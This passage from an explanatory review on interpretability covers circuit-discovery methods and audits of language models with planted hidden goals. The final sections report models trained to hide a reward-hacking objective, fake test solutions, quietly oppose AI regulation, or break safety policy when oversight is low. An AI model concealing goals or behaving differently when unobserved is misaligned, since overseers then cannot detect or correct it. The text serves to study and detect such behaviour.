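ACDC and EAP start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single agent that prunes circuits for many behaviours. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove every edge leaving one part of the model, or stop.

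The agent also observes the circuit's faithfulness, which Khadka defines as

f = 1 − KL(full network, circuit) / KL(full network, everything removed)

A circuit that reproduces the full network's output probabilities exactly scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0. If removing everything gives a divergence of 4 and the circuit's divergence is 0.4, then f is 0.9. The agent's reward at each step is the change in

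Φ = w × (1 − k/3000) − λ × max(0, target − f)

where k is the number of edges left. The first term rewards the agent for removing edges. The second penalises it heavily once faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours, then applied it to seven new ones. After a little extra training on each new behaviour, the agent found circuits with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. The table compares how many edges three methods kept for four behaviours, with faithfulness in brackets. The agent had trained on the first two behaviours.

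| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a later year | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Naming the right person | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Naming a capital city | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

Khadka acknowledges that the agent doesn't find the smallest circuits or use the least compute overall. ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of ten behaviours, though the agent's were usually more faithful, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. The agent needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000 passes, and each new behaviour requires about 40,000 more for extra training. Khadka does show that some skill at pruning carries over to new behaviours. Agents that started from scratch on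 a new behaviour still had circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger after more than twice as much training.

The agent also corrected some of EAP-IG's mistakes. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting these edges lowered faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. Khadka also reports that the circuits for new behaviours contained at least seven-eighths of the parts that earlier researchers had named. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a circuit with several hundred edges can connect to a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLPs.

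Khadka had to leave out one well-known behaviour, the continuation of repeated text, because a faithful circuit needed a starting set of around 16,000 edges. If a goal were spread as widely through a network, the agent could not find the goal's circuit either.

### The same job, different circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the natural assumption that each behaviour has one circuit and that a good program will find it. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models of different sizes. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of words, and only the words changed. The researchers drew them from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed control. For each model, they extracted three circuits per band and three for the control, with fresh words each time.

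Circuits for words in the same frequency band differed nearly as much as circuits for different bands, so the difference between the circuits for rare and common words doesn't necessarily mean that the model copies them in different ways. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 0.385 (shared edges divided by all the edges in either), compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Each circuit still worked almost equally well on the words used to extract the others. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped the other bands, on average 97% as much as their own.

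Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different parts, and the tests distinguished the two.

The circuit found depends on the discovery method as well as the inputs. The overlap between ACDC and EAP-IG circuits ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. In the largest model, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's got 2% of sequences right, compared with 88% for ACDC. This gap is much bigger than the one Khadka found for some behaviours in GPT-2 Small, so a method's performance on one task does not reliably predict its performance on another.

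Faithfulness also depends on which edges count as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the edges common to all five conditions, the looser rule raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because of edges that the search did not select.

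Differences between circuits sometimes accompany differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the importance of every edge in a small Gemma model for each of 64 kinds of addition problem, sorted by the number of digits in each number. The scores fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, and swapping the numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%. Sun didn't exchange circuits between groups, so the cause of the accuracy difference is uncertain.

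Suppose a search returned one list of channels for mazes with the cheese in the training region and a different list for mazes with it elsewhere. The researcher would need to test each circuit on the other set of mazes before inferring that the network has two cheese-seeking mechanisms.

### Searching for the cheese circuit

No published study appears to have run automated circuit discovery on the objective of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an agent's own moves determine what it sees next. This is much less of a problem for the maze network, because a researcher can put the mouse on a decision square and study a single move.

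The metric could be the network's preference for the step towards the cheese over the step towards the corner:

M = log P(step towards the cheese) − log P(step towards the corner)

To make the counterfactual, the researcher moves the cheese onto the route to the corner and changes nothing else. The two steps in the formula stay the same, so M should fall. Suppose, as an invented example, that it falls from +1 to −3. Everything the later layers receive passes through the layer with the 128 channels, so patching all 128 from the second maze into the first produces the whole drop of 4. The researcher searches for a small set of channels that produces most of that drop. Mazes in which the mouse heads for the corner wherever the cheese is would be of little use, because M would hardly change.

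This counterfactual isolates the effect of the cheese better than activations from a random maze, which Mini and colleagues used, because the walls stay the same. If a channel doesn't respond to cheese, its activations are identical in both mazes and patching it has no effect.

Testing channels one at a time takes little compute, but redundancy can make the results misleading. Suppose five channels each record the cheese's position, and the later layers use the position that most of them record. Patching one channel leaves four with the old position, so the mouse's move doesn't change. Patching every channel except one of the five leaves only that one with the old position, so the mouse follows the new position, just as it does when all 128 are patched. Both tests would suggest that none of the five matters. Something like this may be happening in the real network, since setting channel 55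 to zero barely reduced cheese-seeking. In language models, when researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate.

Testing sets of channels would solve this, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 11 channels out of 128. At a million sets per second, trying them all in a single maze would take 77 years.

ACDC needs only 128 tests for each maze because each removal is permanent. The search could remove the first two of the five voting channels it tried without any effect, but removing a third would change the majority, so it would keep the last three. Repeating the search in random orders would reveal the other two, since each of the five would be kept in about 60% of the runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend extracting several circuits from a language model and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

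Gradient ranking is faster still. It estimates the effect of every channel from a few passes, sorts the channels, and patches the top one, the top two and so on, which makes 128 sets to test instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁵. Plain EAP could miss the five channels, because when all of them agree, a small change in one has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero. EAP-IG should do better if the vote is smooth, because it also measures the slope at blends of the two images where the vote is close. However, those blends show two faint pieces of cheese, and the training data had no such images.

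A third option is to learn a mask. Conmy and colleagues adapted this from an earlier method called Subnetwork Probing. Each channel gets a dial *d* between 0 and 1, and the network runs with

activation = d × (original) + (1 − d) × (counterfactual)

Gradient descent then adjusts all 128 dials together to minimise, in simplified form,

KL(full network, masked network) + λ × (sum of the dials)

The first term keeps the network's behaviour the same, and the second pushes each dial towards 0 unless the behaviour needs that channel. At the end, the program rounds every dial to 0 or 1. Because the program adjusts the dials together, it can account for how the channels combine without trying every set. It may not find the smallest set, though, and its results can be misleading. Conmy and colleagues found that learned masks could partly reproduce the target behaviour even in networks whose weights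 they had reset. A maze experiment should therefore include an untrained network, as the probe experiments did.

### The goal is already in the metric

All these methods require someone to choose a metric first. "The step towards the cheese" is a sensible metric only if we already suspect that the mouse wants cheese. The search then returns the channels through which the cheese's position affects whether the mouse takes that step. If the mouse were instead looking for anything yellow, moving the cheese would also move the yellow patch, so the search would return the same channels.

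Moving the cheese, a gem, or a lamp and measuring the total change in M shows whether each object matters to the mouse. This requires only the network's output, without a circuit search. Circuit discovery adds the path that the influence takes through the network. With a more neutral metric, such as the divergence over all five action probabilities, and random mazes as counterfactuals, the search would return everything the network uses to move around, including its wall detectors, so it wouldn't identify a goal.

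Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that the choice of corrupted prompts can change which circuit a search finds. Their method avoids counterfactuals by using only rewordings of the same prompt, and ranks parts of the network by the directions that the gradients have in common. On twelve tasks it did about as well as EAP methods or better. It still needs a loss function for the task, so in a maze someone would have to specify the right move.

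Even with the correct metric, the circuit would run from the cheese's pixels to the chosen move. It would include channels that record where the cheese is and channels that favour going up, without showing which of them makes the cheese a goal. A different counterfactual could help. In the cheese-and-gem experiment proposed earlier, changing only the coloured border would change which object the mouse should approach without moving either object. A search with that counterfactual would leave out channels that only record where the objects are, so the remaining channels would be closer to the objective.

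### Networks with few working weights

Circuits are easier to find in a network with few working connections. One way to get such a network is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of its weights during training, which pushes most of them to zero.

He and colleagues tried this with a graph neural network, which processes points joined by links. They trained it with this penalty to calculate the shortest distance from a starting point to other points. Earlier researchers had shown that such a network must learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm, in which each point repeatedly updates its distance by

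distance(v) = the smallest value of distance(u) + length(u, v) over its neighbours u

The theory predicted that a circuit of ten weights would be enough. EAP and EAP-IG both found those ten among the network's 18,240 edges between individual neurons. Ranking the edges by weight also found them, but that method would not work in an ordinary network that performs many tasks with the same parts.

A second network was trained to calculate distances and to run a breadth-first search, which finds the points that can be reached from the start. Its circuit showed that it used the distances as a shortcut to determine which points could be reached. As in CoinRun, correct outputs may not show which criterion a network uses.

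A drawback of sparse training for understanding an existing agent is that it produces a new network, which may not have learned the same goal. With the maze game, one could check this by training a sparse network with the cheese in the same 5×5 region and seeing whether it also heads for the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. If it does, its smaller circuit would at least suggest what to look for in the original. The shortest-path network is also an unusually easy case, because the answer was already known from theory.

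### Tests with a planted goal

Nobody knows the true goal of most networks, so researchers can't check whether a search has found it. One solution is to plant a goal in a network and ask investigators to find it.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

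Anthropic later released an open version of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Its objective is to get high scores from reward models. Simple methods that used only the model's outputs failed to uncover this objective. A sparse autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active in some of the model's responses, which is a useful hint but doesn't locate the objective or show that the feature influences what the model does.

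Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others try to make users emotionally attached. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

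The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, so it needed no access to the network's activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some of the models. These tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but lowered success by more than three percentage points for models trained more strongly not to confess.

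Sparse autoencoders did help with particular behaviours. In one group of models that quietly oppose AI regulation, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Autoencoder features about regulation led the investigator to ask the right questions, and it found the behaviour in 8 runs. But two of the tools that used only the model's outputs revealed it in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to pass tests. The features pointed to competitive programming, which is closely related, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. These results therefore depend on both the quality of the evidence and how well the investigator, a fairly small model, uses it.

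In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested circuit tracing more directly. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, each by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. In one setting, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low and logging is off. A language model saw ten of the decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the other decisions.

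Some of the Gemma models had learned to explain their rule accurately, and asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. For models that gave no explanation or a false one, gradient scores improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues' explanation fits the corridor example well. The scores from the less useful tools mostly reflected which fact was in the prompt and its value, whether or not the rule used that fact. Gradients were better at picking out the facts that affected the decision. But the gradient scores rank facts in the prompt rather than parts of the network, so even the most useful tool didn't locate the rule inside the model.

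Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would also help with behaviours that arise on their own.

Maze agents would allow a test closer to the natural case, because they get their goals from ordinary training on a reward. One group could train networks from scratch to seek different objects and keep each network's target secret. A second group would get the networks and mazes containing all the objects, and would try to identify each target using circuit searches. A third group would try to identify the targets only by watching the agents move. If the second group did no better than the third, the circuits would add nothing to our knowledge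 of which goal an agent has, even if they correctly showed how it chooses its moves.
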